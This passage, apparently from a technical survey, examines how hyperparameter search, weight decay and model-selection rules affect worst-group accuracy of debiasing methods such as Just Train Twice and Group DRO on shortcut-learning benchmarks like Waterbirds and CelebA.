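This range applies only to the learning rate of 0.00001 and weight decay of 1 that they selected by search for both networks. With batches of 64, 60 epochs are 4,500 steps, and the product of steps and learning rate is 0.045. At a learning rate of 0.001, training reaches the same product in 45 steps, or 0.6 epochs. The strong weight decay matters too, because it stops the first network from memorizing the exceptions. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, ERM with this weight decay still misclassified 64% of the worst training group. Changing either setting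 without retuning $T$ could produce an uninformative set of errors.

The upweighting factor $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ determines how much each group counts in the second training. Liu and colleagues report how much more common each group was among the errors than in the training data. From these ratios, the error set contained roughly 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and four landbirds on land. The share of each group in the second training then follows for any factor:

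| Upweighting factor | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 73% | 4% | 1% | 22% |
| 10 | 50% | 11% | 7% | 32% |
| 100 (chosen) | 13% | 23% | 16% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 19% | 52% |

Raising the factor from 1 to 100 makes the groups much more balanced. Raising it further adds little to the share of the bias-conflicting groups and reduces the share of landbirds on land to almost zero. The best factor depends on which examples are in the error set, which in turn depends on $T$, the learning rate and the weight decay of the first network.

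More than half of the error set consists of waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned but appear there because waterbirds are the rarer class. Giving them extra weight helps. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every image in the set with a random one from the same group made almost no difference (86.0%). When they instead used the group labels to give extra weight to all bias-conflicting images, accuracy reached only 75.9%, well below Just Train Twice. Part of the method's success on Waterbirds therefore comes from balancing the classes, which does not require a first network.

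The chosen settings varied greatly between datasets. The search picked $T = 60$ epochs and a factor of 100 on Waterbirds, $T = 1$ and a factor of 50 on CelebA, and $T = 2$ and a factor of 6 on both text datasets. The chosen $T$ was the largest option on Waterbirds (40, 50 or 60) and on the text datasets (1 or 2), and 6 was the largest of the three factors tried on text. Better values may lie above these ranges.

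A variant of the method adds another timing choice, which is how often to recompute the error set during the second training. Liu and colleagues tested several intervals on Waterbirds and tuned the other settings again for each one. Updating every 10 or 20 epochs gave 77.1% and 72.1%, while updating every 30 or 50 gave 86.8% and 88.6%. The last figure is slightly higher than that of the standard method, which never updates the set.

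### Why the weight decay value says little by itself

Recent experiments vary weight decay in very different training setups, so it helps to have a rough common measure of its strength. With plain SGD or AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, each step multiplies a weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ before the loss changes it. (This follows the usual software convention, which counts the gradient of the penalty as $\lambda\theta$.) A weight that receives no gradient from the loss therefore shrinks over $t$ steps by a factor of

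$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

A momentum of 0.9 makes the exponent about ten times larger. Linear or cosine decay of the learning rate to zero halves the exponent.

| Setup | Weight decay | Starting learning rate | Steps | Share of the weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, usual weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 11,400 | 99% |
| ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, strong weight decay | 1 | 0.00001 | 11,400 | 32% |
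| BERT on MultiNLI | 1 | 0.00001 | 64,400 | 72% |
| BERT on MultiNLI | 3 | 0.00001 | 64,400 | 38% |
| BERT on MultiNLI | 10 | 0.00001 | 64,400 | 4% |

The first two rows use the settings of Sagawa and colleagues, and the others use those of Izmailov and colleagues. The usual weight decay barely shrinks the weights over 300 epochs of training on Waterbirds. The strong weight decay is 10,000 times the usual value, but its exponent is only 100 times larger because the learning rate is 100 times lower. Two runs with a weight decay of 1 also have considerably different exponents. The measure is crude because the loss constantly pushes the weights back up, and because the size of the weights does not affect the output in layers followed by batch normalization. In those layers, smaller weights mainly make each later step change their direction more, which is another way weight decay alters the effective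 learning rate.

One of the newer experiments applies weight decay to language models. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to label messages between patients and clinicians. The groups are nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision. Their method, a variant of Group DRO, tracks a running average of each group's loss and gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult. The multiplier for a group with share $q$ of the adversarial weight is

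$$1 + (U-1)\left(\frac{Gq - 1}{G-1}\right)^{0.75} \quad \text{if } q > 1/G, \text{ and 1 otherwise}$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $U$ a ceiling between 10 and 30. With nine groups and a group that holds a third of the weight, the multiplier is 4.2 for $U$ = 10 and 11.3 for $U$ = 30, so the choice of ceiling matters a great deal.

Fodeh and colleagues report that stronger regularization improved all nine groups and narrowed the range of their validation losses from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. The width of the range fell by a third, from 0.12 to 0.08, although they describe the reduction as roughly twofold. For regularization, they tuned weight decay, trying values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Over about 1,270 steps at their learning rate of 0.0002, even the largest value would shrink a weight that received no other updates by little more than 1%, so it is doubtful that weight decay alone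 produced the improvement. The groups also have no shortcut feature, so the result supports regularization in group-robust training generally but is weaker evidence about shortcuts.

### Changing two settings at once

Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence on shortcuts, though they too were testing their own method. That method, Rank2Replace, divides an image into regions, uses a vision-language model to rank them by relevance to the task, and replaces the less relevant ones with regions from other images during training. In their main comparison, all methods train a small network on fixed image features. They also varied the learning rate and weight decay together, with three values of each, for Rank2Replace and three other methods. One of these is invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes a network if the best final classifier differs between environments.

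The accuracies below are averages of worst-group accuracy over four datasets, from three seeds.

| Method | Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 0.0001 | 53.39% | 58.21% | +4.82 |
| Group DRO | 0.001 | 58.29% | 49.25% | −9.04 |
| IRM | 0.001 | 51.12% | 60.50% | +9.38 |

More weight decay raises Group DRO's result by 4.8 points at the lower learning rate and lowers it by 9.0 points at the higher one. The same weight decay value has a stronger effect per step at a higher learning rate, which may explain the reversal, although IRM gained from more weight decay at the higher rate. The 4.8-point gain is less certain than the 9.0-point fall because Group DRO's result at the lower rate without weight decay has a standard deviation of 2.9 points across seeds.

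Suppose a researcher tunes Group DRO one setting at a time, starting from a learning rate of 0.0001 without weight decay. Adding weight decay raises accuracy by 4.8 points, and raising the learning rate instead adds 4.9 points. Making both changes gives 49.25%, which is lower than the starting point and far below the 63.1% or so expected if the two gains were independent. With IRM, a researcher who chose the learning rate first, without weight decay, would reject 0.001 because it gives lower accuracy than 0.0001 (51.12% against 57.64%). But the best IRM result in the grid uses 0.001 with the strongest weight decay.

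The grid also changes the comparison with Rank2Replace, which scored 65.28% at its default settings. Rank2Replace leads IRM by 7.6 points when both use the default learning rate and no weight decay, but by only 4.8 points against IRM's best cell. When both methods use that cell's settings, IRM beats Rank2Replace. The cell lies in a corner of the grid, so IRM might improve further with a higher learning rate or more weight decay, but picking the best of nine test results slightly inflates IRM's score.

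Training length also interacts with the loss weight in IRM. Feng and colleagues keep the weight on IRM's penalty at 1 for the first 500 steps, then switch to a chosen value between 0.003 and 10,000. With batches of 256, 500 steps is about 26 epochs on Waterbirds but less than one epoch on CelebA. Before the switch, a network may therefore have learned the shortcut thoroughly on Waterbirds but hardly at all on CelebA.

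The most consistent result across these studies is that reweighting and Group DRO lose much of their advantage once a network has fit its training data, and that stopping earlier preserves it. Retraining the last layer makes both ERM and reweighting less dependent on training length. The effect of weight decay is much less consistent. Strong weight decay helped Group DRO on images with a ResNet-50, did not help it on text with BERT, and could help or harm it in a small network on fixed features. Comparing all methods at a single value of weight decay is therefore unfair, and so is reusing a value tuned at a different learning rate.

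A joint search avoids these errors, but the number of runs grows quickly with each added hyperparameter. Three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay make nine combinations for ERM. For Just Train Twice, Feng and colleagues list six values of $T$ and six upweighting factors. Searching over these as well would require 324 combinations, or 972 runs with three seeds each.

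## Experiments on the validation data used for tuning

Researchers need a score to choose among the configurations they try, and the choice of score can matter more than the choice of debiasing method. Several methods that need no group labels in training lose between 14 and 53 points of worst-group accuracy when researchers tune them on average accuracy.

### Four selection rules

The selection rules in common use differ in what they reveal about the shortcut.

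| Selection rule | What the researcher needs | What it reveals about the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on data like the training set | Held-out training data | Nothing, because the shortcut works equally well on these data |
| Worst-group accuracy | A group-labeled validation set | Which configurations fail when the shortcut misleads |
| Accuracy over inferred groups | An algorithm that guesses the groups | As much as the guessed groups resemble the real ones |
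| Score on data from the test distribution | Test data, or data collected in the same way | How each configuration will do in the final evaluation |

Suppose that a search on Waterbirds produces two configurations with the following accuracies, which are invented for illustration.

| Group | Share of training data | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 99.5% | 95% |
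| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 75% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 45% | 88% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 97% | 94% |
| **Average weighted by share** | | **97.4%** | **94.5%** |
| **Worst group** | | **45%** | **88%** |
| **Plain mean of the groups** | | **79.1%** | **91.8%** |

Average accuracy selects A, which relies on the background, and worst-group accuracy selects B. B is 43 points more accurate on waterbirds on land, but this raises the average by only 0.5 points because the group is so small. B is also 4.5 points less accurate on landbirds on land, which lowers the average by 3.3 points. On test data with equal numbers from each group, the average is the plain mean of the group accuracies, so the fourth rule also selects B, without using any group labels.

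A validation set can therefore reveal group information even if nobody looks at the group labels. The standard Waterbirds validation set does so because its backgrounds are as balanced as those of the test data. When group labels are unavailable, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* uses worst-class accuracy for selection. This rule selects A when the validation backgrounds are in their training proportions (94.4% against 93.7% for B), but B when each class is split evenly between backgrounds (91% against 71% for A). *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) avoids this problem by weighting each validation image by its group's share of the training data.

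### Tuning on average accuracy

Liu and colleagues used each of the first two rules to tune three methods that train without group labels: their own Just Train Twice, CVaR DRO, and Learning from Failure. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest loss, and the size of that fraction is a hyperparameter. Learning from Failure trains two networks at the same time. The first network's loss favors examples it already fits well, which pushes it toward the shortcut. The second weights each example by the first network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses, so examples on which only the first network has a high loss count most.

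The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The selection rule also changes the ranking. Learning from Failure beats CVaR DRO on both datasets when tuning uses group labels, but loses on both without them. Tuning without group labels also shrinks Just Train Twice's lead over CVaR DRO on Waterbirds from 10.8 points to 0.5.

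Liu and colleagues found that tuning on average accuracy usually led to weaker weight decay and more epochs. Loss weights lose their effect under those conditions, so this tuning rule tends to disable the mechanism these methods depend on. The table has no row for ERM tuned on average accuracy, so readers cannot tell from it whether the methods still had any advantage over a baseline tuned the same way. Idrissi's team later measured similar drops for a wider set of methods.

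Using average accuracy for early stopping can also be misleading. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tracked a ResNet-34 during training on Waterbirds and found that accuracy on bias-aligned validation images fell for a number of epochs before recovering, while accuracy on bias-conflicting ones kept rising. They interpret this as the network unlearning the shortcut. Bias-aligned images dominate the average, so it fell too, and a researcher who keeps the version with the highest average may get one from before the improvement on bias-conflicting images.

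### Selecting with inferred groups

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, propose a way to select models without group labels. Their method, uLA, uses a deliberately biased classifier to stand in for the missing labels:

1. Train a network on the images alone, without class labels. This is self-supervised learning, in which the network might learn, for example, to recognize two altered copies of the same picture.
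2. Freeze this network and train a single linear layer on top of it to predict the class. A linear layer has too little capacity to memorize the exceptions, so it tends to rely on the shortcut.
3. Sort the validation images into cells by their true class and the class that the biased classifier predicts. Two classes give four cells.
4. Measure the accuracy of each candidate model in every cell and take the mean over cells, or the minimum if there are few classes.
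5. Keep the configuration and epoch with the highest score.

For $K$ classes, the balanced score is

$$\text{BalAcc}(f) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y}\sum_{b}\ \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on images with class } y \text{ and biased prediction } b$$

If the biased classifier used only the background, the four cells on Waterbirds would be exactly the four groups, and the score would select configuration B in the example above. If it classified every validation image correctly, the two cells for its mistakes would be empty, the other two would be the classes, and the score would be mean class accuracy. With backgrounds in their training proportions, mean class accuracy is 96.3% for A and 94.2% for B, so the rule would again select A, the shortcut model.

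Tsirigotis and colleagues tested how much the biased classifier matters by running two hyperparameter searches on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting examples. The correlation between a model's validation score and its group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 (95% interval 0.72 to 0.89) with the self-supervised classifier and 0.69 (0.59 to 0.77) with a biased classifier trained end to end in the ordinary way. The intervals overlap slightly. The researchers explain that a classifier trained in the ordinary way may fit its training set entirely, and the score then carries little information about the groups.

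uLA also uses the biased classifier to adjust the final network's logits during training. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without using group labels at any stage. The comparison table lists ERM without group labels at 72.6% and 47.2%, but these figures match those of Liu and colleagues, who used group labels to tune ERM for worst-group accuracy. ERM tuned without group labels would therefore probably score lower, making uLA's advantage larger than the table shows.

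Group labels in the validation set don't help if a whole group is missing from it. Tsirigotis and colleagues built a task in which the network must recognize an object's shape but sees each shape in only some colors. With three colors per shape, half the test combinations never appear in training or validation. Group DRO scored 46.0% on the balanced test set, ERM 47.7% and uLA 80.5%. They credit uLA's gain here to self-supervised pretraining, since the biased classifier did not recover the colors well.

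#### Groups from a network's own mistakes

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) infers the groups from early errors. After a first stage of one to three epochs, the training examples in each class that the network classifies correctly go to an "easy" leaf of a tree, and the others go to a "hard" leaf. The network then learns to predict the leaf. To score a model, the researchers sort the validation images by predicted leaf, compute the accuracy in each leaf and take the minimum. They use the leaves of this first split even if the tree has grown deeper, to keep the pseudo-groups reasonably large. They use this pseudo-group score to decide when to stop training, whether to split the tree again, and which of 50 to 100 configurations to select.

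The score differs from worst-group accuracy in more than the labels. An image's predicted leaf also determines its predicted class. Accuracy within a leaf is therefore the share of images sent there that belong to the leaf's class, and images from other classes lower it. Suppose the network sends 40 of 50 waterbirds on land to the hard waterbird leaf and the other ten to landbird leaves. If it also sends 40 of 1,000 landbirds to the hard waterbird leaf, accuracy in that leaf is only 50%, although the network classifies 80% of the waterbirds on land correctly. On CelebA, the pseudo-group score after the first split averaged 70.2% on validation data, while true worst-group accuracy on test data was 86.1%.

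The order in which a score ranks the models matters more for model selection than the score's absolute values. The researchers measured the rank correlation between the pseudo-group score and true worst-group accuracy, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order.

| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.71 |
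| Undersampled MNIST | 0.43 |

The task in Undersampled MNIST is to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the digit 8 is rare in training. ERM already reaches 93.9% accuracy on the worst group, so the rare digit is not especially hard, and errors made early in training do not single it out. The method still scored 93.7%, but ERM had no shortcut problem here for it to fix.

These correlations are computed across epochs of the same training run. Two scores that both improve during training will correlate for that reason alone, so a high correlation supports using the score for early stopping more than for choosing between configurations. The uLA correlations are better evidence about tuning because they are computed across models with different hyperparameters.

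#### Groups from visual style

In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) cluster images by texture and color statistics, train Group DRO on the clusters, and tune it on the worst cluster in the validation data. This gave 85.3% on Waterbirds and 80.3% on CelebA. With settings that Sagawa's team had chosen using true group labels, the same method gave 85.3% and 77.9%. Inferred groups were thus good enough for tuning here, although Sagawa's team had tuned its settings for ordinary Group DRO rather than for this method.

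Roburin and colleagues' comparison with Just Train Twice depends heavily on the stopping rule. They report that their method leads by 24.3 points on CelebA, but they trained Just Train Twice without early stopping, and it reached only 56.0%. Liu and colleagues had reported 81.1% for Just Train Twice when they chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy, slightly more than the new method achieved. Roburin and colleagues defend training without early stopping by arguing that the early-stopped models have low average accuracy.

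### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define a measure of what a method loses when the researcher has no validation group labels. Write $s(h)$ for worst-group test accuracy under settings $h$, and $h_{\text{avg}}$ for the settings with the highest average validation accuracy. The *price of unawareness* is

$$\text{PoU} = \frac{\max_h s(h)}{s(h_{\text{avg}})}$$

The ratio is 1 if average accuracy selects the best settings, and larger otherwise. In the example with configurations A and B, it is 88/45, or 1.96. The numerator comes from the settings that do best on the test data, so the ratio is an upper limit on the improvement that tuning on a labeled validation set could give.

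They measured it for ERM and three debiasing methods. One of these, MaskTune, fine-tunes an ERM network on images in which the regions it relied on most are hidden. They also tested their own method, TAB, which has no extra settings to tune. TAB records the loss of every training example at every epoch and divides the examples in each class into two clusters by their loss histories. It then repeats examples from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, and trains a new network on the resulting data.

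The Waterbirds results below are for a ResNet-18. The last column gives the approximate accuracy of the best settings in the search, calculated by multiplying the selected accuracy by the ratio of best to selected accuracy.

| Method | Selected by average accuracy | Mean over all settings tried | Price of unawareness | Best settings, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 | 46% |
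| Learning from Failure | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 | 68% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 | 60% |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 1.53 | 54% |
| TAB | 55.9% | 55.9% | 1.00 | 56% |

For Just Train Twice and MaskTune, selecting settings by average accuracy worked worse than picking one of the tried settings at random. For Learning from Failure, it made almost no difference. So without group labels, a compute-intensive search over a debiasing method's own settings can be useless or even harmful.

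TAB's results support the case for methods that need no tuning. TAB had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of the methods without group labels, and it tied with Learning from Failure on a reduced version of CelebA (40.0%). On Colored MNIST, the full hyperparameter search for Just Train Twice took 14.8 times as long as TAB's slowest run. On a bird dataset with no known shortcut, TAB's average accuracy was about 2 points lower than ERM's, while Just Train Twice's was 5 points lower.

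However, a low price does not mean a method works well. ERM's price is close to 1 because all its settings do badly, and TAB's is exactly 1 because there is only one version to choose from. Researchers who have group labels could get about 68% from Learning from Failure on Waterbirds, 12 points more than from TAB. On CelebA, the same calculation gives about 67% for Learning from Failure and 40% for TAB.

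TAB also still requires a learning rate and a weight decay, so it is only partly free of tuning. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the values that gave ERM the highest average accuracy in its search and used them for every debiasing method except Group DRO. Reweighting methods often need stronger regularization than ERM, so their best scores may be higher than those in the table. The table's figures also conflict with results published elsewhere. Tsirigotis and colleagues list MaskTune at 86.4% on Waterbirds, also without group labels, which is 51 points higher than in this search. Part of the gap may come from their use of a larger model, ResNet-50.

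A newer method removes one particularly sensitive setting, the epoch at which to look for bias-conflicting examples. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains the first network to convergence and then applies a fixed perturbation to its inputs, though users must still choose the perturbation. Predictions on bias-conflicting examples change much more often, because the network has fitted them individually rather than through a shared rule. Rebalancing the training data with these examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using true group labels gave 85.8%, so the method achieved 82% of the possible gain without them.

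### Whether tuning may use group labels

Researchers disagree about whether a method that uses group labels only for tuning should count as working without them. Liu and colleagues consider it realistic to label a validation set. The standard validation sets in their experiments are two to ten times smaller than the training sets, and they also tested whether even fewer labels would be enough.

| Share of the validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
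|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

One tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is only 119 images, about 13 of them waterbirds on land. Labeling that many images takes very little time. Another argument for using group labels in tuning is consistency across methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* applies worst-group selection even to methods designed to work without group labels, so that all methods benefit from the same information.

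The opposing view is that labels used for tuning are still supervision. Even if annotation is cheap, someone must first know what the shortcut is, which a method for unknown shortcuts is supposed to make unnecessary. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) goes further and classifies worst-group tuning as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group information.

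The benchmarks may also make the labels look more useful than they would be in practice. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that earlier evaluations often used validation data with plenty of minority examples. They kept the shortcut as strong in their validation data as in training, and concluded that having so few minority examples makes tuning unreliable. A Waterbirds validation set with the training proportions would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. They also tested a tool that infers labels by clustering maps of the image regions behind each prediction, but it did not solve the problem because it had difficulty with complex features and severe imbalance.

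A further objection is that anyone who has the labels could train on them, as deep feature reweighting does. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* puts deep feature reweighting in the same category as Just Train Twice, since both need group labels for validation data but not for training data. In its table of published results, deep feature reweighting has higher worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds (92.1% against 86.7%) and CelebA (86.9% against 81.1%). These numbers come from different papers with different hyperparameter searches, but they suggest that Just Train Twice does not make the best use of a full labeled validation set.

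The best use of labels could be different when there are very few of them. A group-balanced sample from the 119 images would contain only about 52, which may be too few to fit a last layer with 2,048 inputs. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% when tuned on all 119. None of these studies compared fitting a last layer with tuning at that size.

Each side is right about a different situation. If a practitioner knows the shortcut and can label some images, worst-group tuning is legitimate, and the relevant baselines include methods that train on those labels. If the shortcut is unknown, scores from worst-group tuning are a poor guide to the performance the practitioner can expect. The comparison becomes unfair when a paper tunes one method with group labels and another without them, or presents a result that relied on knowing the shortcut as evidence about cases where it is unknown.

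### Leakage from the test distribution

Group information can also enter through settings inherited from earlier work. Roburin and colleagues give two examples, EIIL and GEORGE, which infer groups and then train on them. Both took their training settings from the paper that introduced Group DRO, which found them using true group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* describes GEORGE as free of group labels at every stage because it chooses among saved versions of a model by accuracy on its inferred clusters, but this description leaves out the origin of the training settings.

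Yu and colleagues studied a related problem in domain generalization, where a network trains on several kinds of data, or domains, such as sketches and paintings, and must perform well on a domain it has never seen. If the hyperparameters are tuned on the test domain, that domain is no longer unseen. A fixed protocol that tunes only on held-out training data does not fully prevent this, because researchers can still use test results to choose which hyperparameter ranges to search.

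Their proposed remedy is to test each trained model on several unseen domains. Let $s_k(h)$ be the accuracy on test domain $k$ under settings $h$. If one configuration has to serve $K$ domains, the best mean accuracy that a researcher can reach by looking at the test data satisfies

$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(h)\ \le\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_h s_k(h)$$

The right-hand side is what tuning separately for each domain would achieve. The two sides are equal only if a single configuration is best on every domain.

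Yu and colleagues compared configurations chosen on held-out training data with those that scored highest on the test data. They used two image collections, DomainNet and NICO++, each divided into two sets of three domains. The table shows how many points of accuracy a researcher gains by choosing the configuration on the test data.

| Test domains | One at a time | Two together | Three together |
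|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Testing on three domains together reduced the gain by 35% to 79%. Even the largest gain, 1.26 points, is far smaller than the differences of 14 to 53 points that Liu and colleagues found between average and worst-group tuning. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues measured average accuracy, which a small group of badly classified images hardly affects.

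Leakage of this size may raise scores without greatly changing the ranking of methods. *HAROOD* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 16 methods for recognizing human activities from body-worn sensors when the person, sensor position, dataset or time changed. Selecting on the test data raised accuracy by nearly 2 points over selecting on held-out training data. The ranking stayed largely the same, although ERM rose from 11th to 8th place with one type of network. The ranking of debiasing methods seems less stable, since changing the selection rule reversed the order of CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure on both of Liu's datasets.

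Waterbirds has only one deliberate shortcut, so the remedy of testing on several domains does not apply directly. An equivalent test would need data with several shortcuts that fail separately, and it would have to evaluate a single configuration of each method on all of them.

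## Comparisons of many methods under one tuning protocol

When researchers tune ERM and debiasing methods under the same protocol, many published gains shrink to a few points. Methods that train on group labels usually still outperform ERM, but the margin depends on the dataset and on how the researchers define the groups.

### Four meanings of a fair comparison

Researchers call a comparison fair for at least four reasons, and a study can meet one standard while violating another.

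| What all methods share | How the comparison can still favor one of them |
|---|---|
| The same settings | The shared learning rate or weight decay may suit one method and cripple another |
| The same search ranges | One method's best values may lie outside the ranges |
| The same budget | A method with more settings gets a thinner search |
| The same information | Some methods cannot use group labels even when they are available |

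Making all methods share the same settings can distort a comparison badly. In an example from outside shortcut learning, *When do complex-valued neural networks help?* (Kumar, 2026) compared ordinary networks with networks that compute in complex numbers on a radio-signal task, with the same 16 configurations available to both types. The complex-valued network led by 22.94 points when all networks had to use one shared configuration, but by 2.46 points when each type used its own best configuration. Kumar traced most of the difference to a high learning rate that disabled units in the ordinary networks at the first training step, while the complex-valued network tolerated it.

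Tuning can also select very different learning rates for different debiasing methods. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on fixed features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. One of their datasets, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car, each of which agrees with the class on 95% of training images. They compared ERM with two methods that learn from pairs of images showing the same car with a different background or object. GRIT finds the main directions in which the features of paired images differ and removes them before training. Prediction consistency penalizes differences between the predictions for the two images. The team selected learning rates of 0.00001 for ERM, 0.001 for GRIT and 0.01 for prediction consistency from a grid of seven.

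No single rate was the first choice for all three methods. The rate chosen for ERM was the lowest in the grid and the rate chosen for prediction consistency was the highest, so better values may lie outside the grid. However, the team reports that validation accuracy for prediction consistency had leveled off.

In this case, however, sharing GRIT's settings would not have hurt ERM. Bai and colleagues also trained ERM with GRIT's learning rate and weight decay and measured worst-group accuracy under two selection rules. The GRIT column below gives results for equal numbers of background and object pairs.

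| Selection rule | ERM, own settings | ERM, GRIT's settings | GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group validation accuracy | 20.4% | 20.6% | 71.9% |
| Validation accuracy weighted by training shares | 15.3% | 27.4% | 51.7% |

The team had fixed one learning rate per method and used it under both selection rules. When they selected models by weighted accuracy, the rate fixed for ERM lowered its score by 12 points, a third of GRIT's apparent 36-point lead. Tuning each method separately is fair to a baseline only if the search uses the same selection rule as the final comparison.

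Methods can have different tuning budgets even when they share the same search ranges for common hyperparameters. In their Waterbirds experiments, Bai and colleagues gave every method the same four learning rates and four weight decay strengths. A full grid would have 16 combinations for ERM but 48 for Group DRO, which also has a step size with three possible values. It would have 112 for LISA, which blends pairs of training examples and has seven possible mixing probabilities.

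A tuning budget can count runs or computing time. Idrissi and colleagues allowed 50 configurations per method, but one epoch took about 5 minutes with group subsampling, 39 with ERM or Group DRO, and 74 with Just Train Twice. If every method had been given the same computing time, group subsampling could have run for nearly eight times as many epochs as ERM.

### The first shared test beds

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued for tuned baselines in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their DomainBed software runs many methods for generalizing to unseen domains through the same random search and selection rules. They found that carefully tuned ERM matched the specialized methods. However, they measured average accuracy on a new domain, which can hide failures on small groups. The finding also does not always hold. In the HAROOD benchmark, ERM ranked no higher than 8th of 16 methods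 with one type of network.

In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) compared seven debiasing methods under a single tuning policy and varied the distribution of the tuning data. The results depended strongly on that distribution, so even under a shared policy, a ranking holds only for the kind of validation data used for tuning.

BiasBed (Kalischek et al., 2023) added formal significance tests. It covers methods meant to stop networks from relying on an object's texture instead of its shape. Training was unstable for some of these methods, and several showed no significant benefit.

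### Fifty configurations for every method

Idrissi and colleagues applied this approach to the standard worst-group benchmarks. They compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, drew 50 random configurations for each method and dataset, and trained each configuration five times, for a total of 7,000 training runs. The repeats used different random seeds but the same 50 configurations, so the reported spreads omit variation from the random choice of configurations.

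The table gives average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets. The last two columns show this accuracy minus the drops the team reported when they selected models by average validation accuracy, and when they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping.

| Method | Group labels in training | Full search | Selection without group labels | Weak regularization only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
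| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 64.2% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 61.1% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

After a full search, Just Train Twice is only 0.6 points better than ERM, and simple class reweighting beats both. Group labels matter more for model selection than for training. ERM selected with group labels (73.5%) beats every method selected without them, including Group DRO, which trains on those labels.

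The last column confirms the theoretical prediction that reweighting depends more on regularization than subsampling does. With weak regularization, group reweighting's lead over ERM shrinks from 4.9 to 2.3 points, while group subsampling's lead grows from 5.3 to 13.2. The learning curves show the same pattern. Class reweighting, group reweighting and Group DRO reached their highest worst-group accuracy early and then declined, while group subsampling stayed fairly stable, especially on Waterbirds.

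But averages over four datasets hide large differences. Group DRO ranks first because of MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and no other method exceeded 69.6%. Without MultiNLI, group subsampling leads with 82.2%, ahead of Group DRO and group reweighting at 81.3% and ERM at 75.5%. Idrissi and colleagues attribute the exception to the weakness of the shortcut, since negation words appear in only 7% of MultiNLI's training examples. Balancing the groups by subsampling is a drastic response to such a weak shortcut because it keeps just 9,126 of 206,175 examples, while Group DRO can adjust the weights more gently.

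ERM's near-tie on Waterbirds also depended on a thorough search. The five best ERM configurations ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, while the five best for group subsampling ranged from 87.9% to 89.1%. If the search had found only the fifth-best configuration of each method, the gap would have been 8.5 points instead of 3.5.

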